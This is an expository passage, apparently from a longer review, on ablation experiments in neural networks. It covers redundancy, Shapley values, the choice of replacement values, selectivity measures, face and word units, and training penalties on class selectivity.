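When units are ablated one at a time, the perfectly selective ones seem useless and the completely unselective ones seem essential. A moderate number of such pairs would be enough to weaken the correlation between selectivity and damage, even if the network relied heavily on its selective units as a group.

A duplicate does not always protect a network. If the network answered "cat" only when A + B was greater than 1.5, removing either unit would make it fail, although the remaining unit would still separate cats from dogs perfectly. Retraining could fix this by adjusting a weight. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from each of the two most important layers of VGG-19, in separate experiments, and then retrained the network. One pass through the training data brought top-five accuracy to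 within one percentage point of the original. They repeated the process until about 80% of a layer's filters were gone, and the network still recovered to within four points. The network may have relearned the lost information from the training images, so its recovery doesn't prove that the surviving filters already carried that information.

The same team looked for redundancy by ablating pairs of units in its small digit network, after single ablations had shown that the units had different effects. Removing unit 12 lowered accuracy by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing unit 19 mainly affected the digit 1 and lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points. Removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

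Removing two units together often did more damage than the two single ablations combined. With one pair, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes only when both units were removed. Gains from removing two units could also exceed the sum of the separate gains. Removing units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.2 points, compared with 3.1 and 0.5 points for removing each alone.

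Meyes and colleagues interpret the extra damage as evidence that the units carried the same information, but units that carry different information could also produce it. Suppose the correct digit's score is 3 higher than that of its closest rival, and two units that detect different pen strokes each contribute 2 to this lead. Removing either unit reduces the lead to 1, so the network still answers correctly, but removing both reduces it to −1, and the network gets the digit wrong.

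Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found that even meaningless disturbances can do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. MambaVision is an image classifier that alternates between two types of processing block. Removing all the blocks of one type reduced accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. The researchers then disturbed the same blocks by the same amount but shuffled the changes among the channels, so that they no longer corresponded to what the blocks had computed. The combined loss was then 1.4 to 2.5 times the sum of the separate losses. For most of the pairs of neighbouring blocks they tested, shuffled disturbances reproduced the extra damage. Extra damage from removing a pair is therefore weak evidence of redundancy unless researchers also run this kind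 of control.

It is also unclear which layers are most redundant. Amjad and colleagues thought that deeper layers were more redundant, and that units in the first layer of their CIFAR-10 network were informative mainly in combination. Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, used a measure designed for groups of neurons and instead found that redundancy dominated the first layer and joint information dominated the last.

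### Sharing credit among units

Game theory has a standard way to divide a group's reward among players whose contributions depend on one another, the Shapley value. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to the units of a trained network. The value of unit i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where n is the number of units and V(S) is the network's performance when only the units in the set S are intact. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out unit i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. An equivalent procedure is to ablate every unit, restore them one by one in random order, and record how much performance improves when unit i returns. Its Shapley value is the average improvement over all possible orders.

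In the duplicate case, restoring unit A adds 50 points of accuracy if it returns before B and nothing if it returns after, so its Shapley value is the average, 25. In the exclusive-or case, restoring A adds 50 points only if B has already returned, so its value is again 25. The Shapley value avoids the misleading extremes of 0 and 50 that single ablation gives, but it is the same for a spare copy as for half of a joint code.

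A large network has too many subsets of filters to test them all. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, by sampling random orders and concentrating on the filters that might belong in the top 100. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

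These results are compatible because 20 random filters have only about a 2% chance of including any of the top 20. A network can be robust to random ablation, as in the DeepMind experiments, and still depend heavily on a tiny fraction of its units. But high Shapley values do not show that these units are selective, since a unit needed for every class could easily score higher than one needed for a single class.

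*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) reports similar units in digit networks with 200 hidden units. When training penalised large weights, most units contributed almost nothing, while a few hubs contributed to several digits. Removing the top 40 units reduced accuracy to chance. Without the penalty, units contributed more evenly, and removing the top 40 left accuracy at 50%. Training therefore partly determines how much a network depends on a few units.

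They also adapted the method to image generators by calculating each filter's contribution to every pixel. In a face generator with 1,987 filters, the early filters contributed to whole facial features and the late ones to edges and textures. Bau and colleagues had found a similar order in their generators.

### Zero, the mean and other replacements

Ghorbani and Zou replaced each removed filter's output with its mean, to keep the average signal to the next layer unchanged. Both sides in the original dispute had used zero. Fixing a unit at a constant c is equivalent to deleting it and adding w × c to the bias of each unit it feeds, where w is the connecting weight, so any constant other than zero shifts those biases.

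Morcos and colleagues found that, in their CIFAR-10 networks, cumulatively ablating units to their mean activation did significantly more damage than ablating them to zero, so they used zero throughout. Amjad and colleagues got mixed results. Zero usually did less damage in ReLU networks trained with dropout, especially in the second layer, but the mean did less damage in some networks trained with the L2 penalty.

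ReLU units often output zero, which may explain why replacing a unit's output with zero can do less damage than replacing it with the mean. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest, so its mean is 1. Replacing its output with zero changes nothing for 90% of the images, while replacing it with 1 changes the output for every image, to a value the unit never normally takes. The mean is the closer replacement for a unit that always outputs between 4 and 6, because it is never off by more than 2, while zero is off by at least 4. Training with dropout would also favour zero, because the network has already trained with some of its units set to zero.

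The choice of replacement value matters for the dispute over selectivity. A ReLU unit that is active for only one of ten classes already outputs zero for the other nine, so setting it to zero can't change the network's answers on 90% of the images. This limits how much overall accuracy can fall. Replacing the unit's output with its mean could change answers on any image, so a comparison between selective and unselective units could come out differently.

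Several recent works on language models compare replacing a component's output with zero and replacing it with its mean. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both the component's average output and its variation between inputs, while mean ablation removes only the variation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) measured how much the choice matters in seven language models. In five models whose units had means close to zero, the drops in performance from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more. In GPT-2, whose units often have means well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

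Any constant can do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input, which is what an ablation should measure. Spoofing happens when the replacement value itself misleads later layers, either by making one input look like another or by creating a combination of activities that never occurred in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

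a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the intact network's output for input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L measures the difference between them, and E is the average over inputs. No other method that uses the same replacement value for every input can do less damage on average. For a typical component of GPT-2 small, on a task that involves completing sentences with the right name, optimal ablation did 11% of the damage of zero ablation and 33% of the damage of mean ablation, so most of the damage measured by the two older methods on this task came from spoofing.

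The problem can be just as serious in vision networks. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of vectors called tokens, one for each patch. Some models add register tokens, which correspond to no patch and can hold information about the image as a whole. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, replaced the registers in several ways and measured the effect on classification, segmentation and the matching of patches between images. These are the classification and segmentation results for a small version of DINOv3:

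| Replacement for the registers | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Zeros | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| Mean values | 62.1% | 78.6% |
| Random noise with the same mean and variance | 62.0% | 78.6% |
| Registers from other images | 62.0% | 78.6% |

The model needed only plausible values in its registers, and registers from a different image worked equally well. Zero ablation alone would have suggested that the model needed the information in them. Tests with plausible replacement values could also detect real dependence. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the token that summarises the whole image with its mean value, accuracy fell to 0.1%, as it did with zeros.

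Resample ablation replaces a unit's activity with its real activity from another image, but this can still produce an unrealistic state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric argument in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activities of two units, plotted against each other, always fall within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. One image gives the point (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first unit's activity from the first image into the second produces (1, 1), a combination of normal values that lies outside the circle, 1.41 from the origin. Some pairs of images will cause this problem for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

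Such a state is harmless if its difference from normal activity doesn't affect later layers. If h is the normal activity, v is the change and W holds the next layer's weights, then v has no effect on that layer whenever W(h + v) = Wh. In what Grant and colleagues call pernicious cases, the unusual state activates a pathway that normal inputs never activate. The network may then give the answer the researchers predicted, but only because of that pathway.

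Checks of how unusual the altered activity looks can miss these cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models and tried to identify the interventions that worked through them. On a task about pronouns, two standard measures of distance from normal activity scored 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that forces later neurons back into their normal ranges and checks whether the answer stays the same scored at least 0.82 when the pathway drove individual neurons outside those ranges, but it was unreliable when only the combination of activities was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on abnormal activity that this method can detect, so the problem may be uncommon in practice.

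Kousar and Zia also used their shuffled disturbances to check single ablations. If removing a block does more damage than a shuffled change of the same size, the block's content matters. In DeiT-Small, a standard vision transformer, the real ablation caused a drop up to 4.2 points larger than the shuffled one did. In the smallest MambaVision, the average difference between the two was close to zero, but removing a block caused an average drop of only 0.34 points, which left little room for a difference. Shuffling can also do damage of its own, so it is not a neutral control. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, it caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation, perhaps because it moved large values into channels whose values are normally small.

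Neither DeepMind nor the MIT group ran controls like these in 2018, but Bau and colleagues' ski resort experiment is a rough substitute. Setting 492 units to zero should disturb a layer far more than setting 20 to zero. Yet removing the 492 least important units barely affected the recognition of ski resorts, while removing the 20 most important almost eliminated it. Spoofing may have changed the exact figures, but the size of the disturbance can't explain that difference.

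The door experiments in image generators are more exposed to this problem. Bau and colleagues forced 20 units to high levels at once, a combination that may never occur in normal use, so the generator could have produced the doors by a process it doesn't normally use. But the doors appeared mainly on buildings and matched the style of the wall, which suggests that the generator was using much of its normal process.

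### Lesions in a microprocessor

Even a perfect ablation method would leave open what a damaged part was for. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. The chip has 3,510 transistors and ran early home computers and games consoles. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

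A part can be necessary for one behaviour without being specialised for it, as with the transistors in a chip that runs three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. No transistor on the chip is specific to a game, although a researcher who knew nothing about computers might call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor". Each transistor helps to carry out a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, and a game fails if it needs an operation that the damaged chip can't perform.

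Removing the bed unit in the Places AlexNet lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" more than on any other scene that Zhou and colleagues mention, but that does not make it a youth hostel unit. Its effect on that class depends on which scenes were in the training data and which of them can be recognised without beds. With a different list of scenes, the same unit might look like a hospital unit or a furniture shop unit.

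Jonas and Kording accept that their chip lesions could have been more informative if the experiment had isolated a single function, for instance by making the chip repeat one arithmetic operation. Starting a game uses many operations at once, so its failure reveals little about the missing part. Defenders of single-unit studies can reasonably reply that image networks allow much narrower tests. Researchers can identify a unit as a bed detector from the images that activate it, before any ablation, and then check whether removing it affects scenes with beds. In a generator, they can also check whether the predicted object disappears while the rest of the picture stays the same.

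This reply is strongest when researchers predict the damage before removing the unit and the damage is specific. It supports the claim that a network uses a bed detector to recognise bedrooms, but not that the unit exists for that purpose or does nothing else. It also doesn't apply to every unit, because Zhou and colleagues could predict which scene would be worst affected for fewer than half of the units they tested.

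## What counts as a selective unit

Researchers disagreed about selective units partly because they used the word "selective" for several properties. Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind called a unit selective if it favoured one output class. The MIT group was often more interested in units that respond to a visual concept, such as a lamp, in images of any class. Other researchers have ablated units that prefer edges at a certain angle, or that respond more to faces than to objects. A unit can be highly selective in one of these senses and barely selective in another.

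### What the measures reward

| Measure | Which units score high | What the score does not reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | Units whose mean activity for one class is far above their average for the rest | How many other classes also activate the unit, and how much its activity varies within a class |
| Mutual information with the class | Units whose activity narrows down the class, in whatever pattern | Whether the classes that activate the unit have anything in common |
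| Concept alignment (IoU) | Units that are highly active in the same image regions as a labelled concept | Concepts that nobody labelled, and activity below the threshold |
| Orientation selectivity | Units that respond to edges at one angle much more than to edges at others | Which object the edge belongs to |

The class selectivity index is hard to interpret in networks with many classes. Suppose a unit is equally active for k of n classes and silent for the rest. If its activity for each of the k classes is 1, the mean over the classes other than any one of them is (k − 1)/(n − 1), and the index is

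(n − k) / (n + k − 2)

A unit that is equally active for 100 of 1,000 classes and silent for the rest scores 900/1,098, or 0.82. It does not favor any one class, but the 900 silent classes lower the average used for comparison. In a network with ten classes, a unit that is equally active for two and silent for the rest scores 0.80. Similar scores can therefore describe very different units in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and the DeepMind group studied both.

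Mutual information ranks such units in the opposite order:

| Unit in a network with 1,000 equally common classes | Class selectivity index | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Active for 1 class | 1.00 | 0.01 bits |
| Active for 100 classes | 0.82 | 0.47 bits |
| Active for 500 classes | 0.33 | 1.00 bit |

Neither score depends on which classes activate the unit. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, and a unit that is active for 100 of them gets the same two scores as one that is equally active for 100 unrelated classes. Concept alignment could distinguish them, because the first unit's active regions would overlap with labelled dogs. A unit that responds only to vertical edges has very high orientation selectivity, but its class selectivity index is probably close to zero because vertical edges occur in photographs of almost everything.

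These differences affect how to read earlier results. In the AlexNet layers that Kanda and colleagues studied, the median selectivity index was about 0.9, the score of a unit equally active for about 54 of the 1,000 categories and inactive for the rest. Their example of a non-selective unit scored 0.71, equivalent to about 170 categories, and they acknowledge that "relatively non-selective" might be a better name. When they found that deleting less selective units did more damage, they were mostly comparing fairly selective units with very selective ones.

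### The Monarch butterfly units

In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) applied several selectivity measures to the same units in AlexNet. They recorded the activity of 233 units in the fifth convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly.

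Besides the class selectivity index, they computed two other scores. Precision is the largest share of a unit's 100 most activating images that belong to a single class. Top-class selectivity is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image from any other class does. They also recalculated the index for each unit's second-favourite class, which should be low if the unit really singles out one class. The averages were:

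| Layer | Index, favourite class | Index, second-favourite class | Precision | Top-class selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 0.491 | 0.464 | 9.6% | below 0.25% |
| fc6 | 0.844 | 0.821 | 12.1% | below 0.25% |
| fc7 | 0.848 | 0.831 | 15.4% | below 0.25% |

The index was nearly as high for the second class as for the first, as it was for the unit with 100 equal classes. One fc7 unit scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among its top images was "orangutan", at 14%.

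Two invented examples in the same work show that the index can overstate or understate a unit's selectivity. A unit that is active for one image of a class and inactive for all others scores 1, the same as a perfect detector for the class. A unit that is strongly active for every image, but slightly more so for those of one class, scores only 0.06, even though a suitable threshold would pick out that class without error.

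Gale and colleagues suggest that these flaws may help explain why Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind found that selective units were not especially important. Errors in a measure do weaken its correlation with other variables. But Morcos and colleagues got broadly similar results with mutual information, which doesn't share these particular flaws, so the index's flaws are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

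Precision can also mislead, because a unit can score high on it while missing most images of a class. One fc6 unit has a class selectivity index of 0.92, and 95 of its top 100 images show Monarch butterflies. It is a butterfly detector by the standard the MIT group had used for Places-CNN. Yet 72 of the 1,241 Monarch photographs don't activate it at all, and a threshold that admits only its top 60 images includes 59 Monarchs and excludes the other 1,182.

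Top-class selectivity, by contrast, understates how selective a unit is, because a few unusual images from other classes can sharply lower its score. Even an output unit trained to activate for goldfinches scored only 8.4%. After softmax, which turns the output scores into probabilities, the corresponding unit scored 95.2%. Gale and colleagues concede that the measure is too narrow, so the very low averages for hidden layers make the units look less selective than they are.

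In a follow-up, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, turned to measures from signal detection. For each unit they looked for the class and threshold that maximise

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Recall is the share of the class's images above the threshold, and specificity is the share of all other images below it. The highest-scoring unit, another one that responded to Monarchs, scored 0.91. The researchers report that over 99% of the images above its threshold were not Monarchs, although a score of 0.91 implies at most about 98%. They conclude that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers.

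There are many false alarms mainly because only 0.17% of the images are Monarchs. A unit that was active for every Monarch and for only 1% of other images would still produce about 7,200 false alarms and 1,241 hits. An informedness of 0.91 means that the unit is at least 11 times as likely to exceed its threshold for a Monarch as for another image. Such a unit can't identify a Monarch by itself, but its activity is strong evidence that later layers can combine with the activity of other units.

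The follow-up also tested activation maximisation, the method named specifically in the DeepMind warning. Volunteers looked at images generated to activate each unit as much as possible and judged whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of them answered yes for 59.3% of output units, but for only 4.3% of units in conv5 and 3.1% in fc6. Volunteers were to answer no if they saw only a shared colour, shape or texture, so these figures leave out units that detect simpler features.

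The methods can give very different results for the same unit. People described the images generated for one conv5 unit as dogs, and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but its mean activation was highest for the class "monitor".

Concept alignment did not guarantee class selectivity either. Gale and colleagues examined the units with the highest IoU for "bus" in three networks, two versions of GoogLeNet and a VGG-16. On average, buses activated these units more than other images did, but none reached the 75% precision that the MIT group had required in 2014. At least one unit had no bus photograph among its top 60 images.

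The bus test is a weaker objection to concept alignment than it seems, because IoU measures where in an image a unit is active, whereas the test used one class label per photograph. If a unit responds to a bus in a photograph labelled "traffic light", the response counts as a false alarm. The test does show that a unit labelled "bus detector" can't be assumed to reliably separate photographs of buses from all others.

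### Edge detectors in early layers

Ukita (2018) ablated filters that were selective for orientation, a property neuroscientists have long studied in the visual cortex. Amjad and colleagues summarise the result in a later version of their paper, *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018). In shallow layers, ablating orientation-selective filters harmed classification more than ablating unselective ones. In deeper layers, ablating filters had little overall effect.

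For class selectivity, the DeepMind group had found the reverse. In the early layers of its CIFAR-10 network, ablating the more class-selective feature maps did less damage. The two results are compatible if the same units are selective in one sense and unselective in the other. Suppose an early layer has one unit for vertical edges and another for blue areas. The blue unit would be most active for airplanes and ships, which often appear against sky or water, so it would have the higher class selectivity index. Removing it would mainly affect those two classes, while removing the edge unit could affect all ten, so the less class-selective unit would be more important. Confirming this explanation would require measuring both kinds of selectivity in the same units.

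Even in the first layer, a network's reliance on a unit depends on the network's training as well as the unit's tuning. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* compares a standard network with one whose training imitated the development of human vision. The study ablated first-layer units according to their sensitivity to colour or to fine detail. The effects of removing the least and most sensitive units differed more in the network with the more human-like training.

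### Units that linear probes find informative

Researchers often look for informative units with a linear probe, a classifier that predicts an image's class from a weighted sum of unit activities. Hayne and colleagues trained such probes on the groups of units they ablated, to test whether the units with the most readable information were also the ones the network needed. In AlexNet, they did this for 50 classes. They defined selectivity as the difference between a unit's mean activity for the target class and its mean activity for other classes. Unlike the class selectivity index, this difference grows with the strength of the response.

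The probes were most accurate for groups that were either much more or much less active for the target class than for other classes. Ablating the groups that were less active for the target class had no effect on the network's ability to identify it. Even among units that favoured the class, only the most active groups had large effects when ablated, so probe accuracy was a poor guide to ablation damage.

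Part of this mismatch arises because ablation sets the unit to zero. A unit that is active for almost everything except juncos is already near zero for a junco photograph, so ablating it changes almost nothing there. A probe can still use the low activation to recognise juncos, and the network might too.

### Removing face, body and word units

Neuroscientists locate face areas in the brain by comparing responses to faces with responses to other pictures. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, applied the same method to an AlexNet trained to tell images apart without class labels. They found separate sets of units that responded significantly more to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. In layer fc6, 35.7% of units belonged to one of these sets, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network, where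 the preferences were much weaker.

To measure recognition, they trained an output layer for the 1,000 ImageNet categories on top of the unchanged network. They then set all the face units in every layer to zero, and did the same separately for each of the other three sets. Each removal harmed different categories. Across the 1,000 categories, the losses from removing one set were almost uncorrelated with the losses from removing another (0.02 on average).

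Removing the face units lowered top-five accuracy by an average of 53.2 percentage points in the ten categories it affected most. Removing the scene units instead raised accuracy in the same ten categories by 2.4 points. The researchers chose the ten categories using one set of images and measured the losses on another, which avoids the selection problem in some earlier ablation experiments. Removing random groups of the same size produced no meaningful differences between categories, so the number of units removed does not by itself explain the pattern.

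The categories most affected by removing face units included several dog breeds, "seat belt" and "cradle". Removing word units impaired the recognition of insects, padlocks and wallets. ImageNet has no category for faces or words, so the experiment could not directly test the recognition of either. The results show that units with a shared preference also share a function, but the preference doesn't fully describe that function.

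More recent work has tested abilities that match the units' preferences more closely. *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating word-selective units in models that process images and text impaired reading but left general visual and language comprehension intact. Ablating random units did not have this selective effect.

In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model for images, sound and text so that units close together on a two-dimensional sheet respond alike. Units with similar preferences formed clusters. Suppressing a cluster selectively impaired the model's perception, and stimulating one biased it.

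*Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* uses "selective" more narrowly, for units whose activity distinguishes one person's face from another's. Perturbing these units in a face-recognition network likewise showed they were important for recognising faces.

These results are for groups of units, and which units belong to a group depends on how selectivity is measured. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, compared four measures of face selectivity in a VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects. The first requires the average response to faces to be at least twice the size of the average response to objects. The second, d′, divides the difference between the two averages by the spread of the responses. The other two are statistical tests. At individual positions in the feature maps, up to 20% of units were face-selective by the first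 measure and at most 3% by the others. For whole feature maps, d′ gave the highest share, up to 35%.

None of the four measures was a good guide to importance. Lado and Dobs ranked the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by the effect of removing them and compared this ranking with each measure. The strongest correlation, for the twice-as-strong measure, had a magnitude of only 0.29. However, classifiers trained to identify people from the activity of 96 feature maps did about equally well whichever measure had been used to choose the maps. A set of units can thus contain plenty of information about faces even if the measure used to select them poorly predicts which ones the network relies on most.

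A statistically clear preference can also be small. The face region that AlKhamissi and colleagues identified has a d′ of 0.36, well below the cut-off of 0.65 that Lado and Dobs used. If responses to faces and to other categories are normally distributed with equal variance, a d′ of 0.36 means that a random face produces a higher response than a random picture from another category only about 60% of the time. Many such units together can carry a reliable signal, which may be why removing a group of them causes clear deficits even though each is only a weak face detector.

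### Five claims about selective units

"Selective units matter" can stand for at least five claims, and the evidence differs for each:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Units that favour one output class matter more than others to overall accuracy | Mostly negative: Morcos and colleagues and Kanda and colleagues found no positive relationship, though Amjad and colleagues found one within layers of some small networks |
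| Units that favour one output class matter to particular classes | Positive: Zhou and colleagues found larger worst-class drops for more selective units |
| A single hidden unit can reliably detect an object | Negative for the networks that Gale and colleagues tested |
| Units selective for simple features matter to overall accuracy | Positive for orientation in early layers, as Ukita found |
| Groups of units selective for a broad category matter to related abilities | Positive for faces, bodies, scenes and words, as Prince and colleagues found, with support from other work on face recognition and reading |

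DeepMind based its warning about studying selective units on evidence about the first claim. Researchers who study a lamp unit or a group of face units usually rely on the second or fifth claim.

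## Whether networks need to learn class-selective units

Ablation tests a trained network, whose later layers have adapted to the presence of every unit. Removing the bed unit from one AlexNet showed that the network relied on it to recognise bedrooms, but not whether an AlexNet that never developed a bed unit would have learned to recognise them equally well in some other way.

A network may therefore depend heavily on selective units that it didn't need to learn. Redundancy can also make each selective unit look dispensable, even if no network could learn the task without any selective units.

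Leavitt and Morcos made this argument in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020). Morcos, the first author of the DeepMind paper, was by then at Facebook AI Research. The two researchers controlled how selective the units became during training, instead of removing selective units afterward.

### A penalty on selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos added a second term to the loss that training reduces:

loss = −Σ y log(ŷ) − α × μ

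The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The sum runs over the classes, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the probability the network gives each class. In the second term, μ is the network's mean class selectivity index. The researchers averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that wide layers would not dominate. They left out the output layer, which has one unit per class and has to be selective.

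A negative coefficient α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and an α of zero gives ordinary training. The further α is from zero, the more selectivity counts relative to accuracy.

Suppose training could reach either of two solutions. Solution A has a cross-entropy of 2.00 and a mean selectivity of 0.35, and solution B has 2.05 and 0.22. With α at 0, the loss is just the cross-entropy, so A has the lower loss. With α at −1, the mean selectivity is added to the cross-entropy, which gives losses of 2.35 for A and 2.27 for B. Training then favours B, even though it fits the labels slightly worse.

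Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and trained ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting.

| Network | Mean selectivity, ordinary training | Mean selectivity with penalty | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
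| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 (2.5-fold reduction) | No change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 (20-fold reduction) | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | About 0.07 (5-fold reduction) | Fell by 0.5% |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 (10-fold reduction) | Fell by about 1% |

ResNet18 networks could lose most of their class selectivity with little or no drop in accuracy, but accuracy suffered once mean selectivity fell below about 0.10.

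The improvement in ResNet18 is weaker evidence that ordinary levels of selectivity are harmful. Tiny ImageNet has only 500 training images per class, so a network can easily overfit, and many kinds of penalty might have helped. Leavitt and Morcos report no comparison with a penalty unrelated to selectivity, and neither CIFAR-10 network improved.

Rewarding selectivity lowered the accuracy of all three networks, even at the smallest positive α tested. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% when α reached 5. ResNet18 was 6% more accurate when selectivity was penalised at α = −2 than when it was rewarded at α = 2.

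Permanently inactive units don't fully explain this damage. The reward produced many of them in ResNet20, which reduces a network's capacity, but accuracy still collapsed when Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with leaky ReLU units, which can't get stuck at zero. At an α of 0.7, when ResNet20 had already lost 5% of its accuracy, most units were still active for over 80% of images, so they weren't raising their index by staying silent for nearly every image.

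The effect of the penalty also depended on which layers it was applied to. Penalising selectivity in only the first three layers raised ResNet18's accuracy and made little difference to ResNet20's. Penalising only the last three layers raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, over a narrow range of α, and lowered ResNet20's. Class selectivity therefore seems more useful near the output.

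Whether lower selectivity helps a network also depends on how the network is tested. A follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), tested networks on altered images. According to a plain-language summary by Facebook AI (2020), networks with lower selectivity were more robust to blur and noise but more vulnerable to images deliberately altered to cause errors.

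### Whether selectivity moved into combinations of units

A network could satisfy the penalty without giving up any class information. Suppose one unit outputs 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and another does the reverse. Training could replace them with two mixed units:

| Unit | Output for cats | Output for dogs | Class selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.1 |

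Neither mixed unit is very selective, but 5.5A − 4.5B is exactly 1 for cats and 0 for dogs. The next layer could compute this combination and work as it did before.

Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. The first used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the combinations of units in one layer that correlate most strongly with combinations of units in another. If the units of one layer are a reversible mixture of those in the other, as in the example, the CCA distance between the layers is zero.

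Two networks trained from different starting weights always differ somewhat. As a baseline, the researchers measured the distances between the 20 networks trained with the same penalty (190 pairs). They then compared each of these networks with each of 20 ordinary ones (400 pairs). If the penalty had only mixed the units, the two sets of distances should have been similar, but penalised networks were further from ordinary ones than from each other. This was true at every penalty strength in ResNet20 and at all but the weakest in ResNet18, and stronger penalties produced larger differences.

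CCA shows that the penalty did more than mix the units, but it doesn't show that the penalty removed selectivity. For the second test, the researchers searched each layer for its most selective directions by adjusting a set of perpendicular axes, as many as there were units, to make the class selectivity index as high as possible. They then measured the index along these axes on different images. The best axes were always more selective than the units, as expected from a search. But their selectivity fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had also reduced selectivity in combinations of units.

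These tests also help address a simpler loophole, in which a network lowers a unit's index by adding a constant to its output. A unit with a mean activity of 1 for cats and 0.2 for everything else has an index of 0.67. Adding 10 to its output lowers the index to 0.04, and the next layer can subtract the 10. CCA ignores such constants, and in the second test the researchers subtracted each axis's lowest value before computing its index. They also found that the penalty lowered precision, the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to one class. Adding a constant can't change precision, because it doesn't change how the images rank.

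In the last two convolutional layers, however, the selectivity of the best axes was very similar whatever the strength of the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that being close to the output may weaken the penalty's effect. This is plausible because a ResNet's output layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's activities, averaged over positions. A network that classifies well must therefore have combinations of units in that layer that separate the classes. Near the output, the penalised networks seem to have moved class selectivity from single units into combinations. The claim that networks can do without class selectivity is therefore better supported for single units than for directions in general.

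### Selective units early in training

Facebook AI asked whether class selectivity helps networks function or is only a byproduct, in which case studying it to understand networks would be like studying a car's exhaust to understand how the car moves. It was unclear why networks learned selectivity if they could do without it.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied this question by tracking how selectivity changes during training. The team, which included Leavitt and Morcos, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's layer groups during the first epoch, after only about a fifth of the training images. It then fell over the next few epochs in the first three groups and settled at a lower level, but stayed high in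 the last group.

The researchers cumulatively ablated units at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third groups of layers, this did more damage early in training than later. The pattern was less clear in the second group. Ablating units in random order did about the same damage throughout training.

This makes selective units more important early in training than later, but not more important than other units, except in the last group. In the first three groups, random ablation did more damage than selective ablation at every stage. In the last group, removing the most selective units first did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

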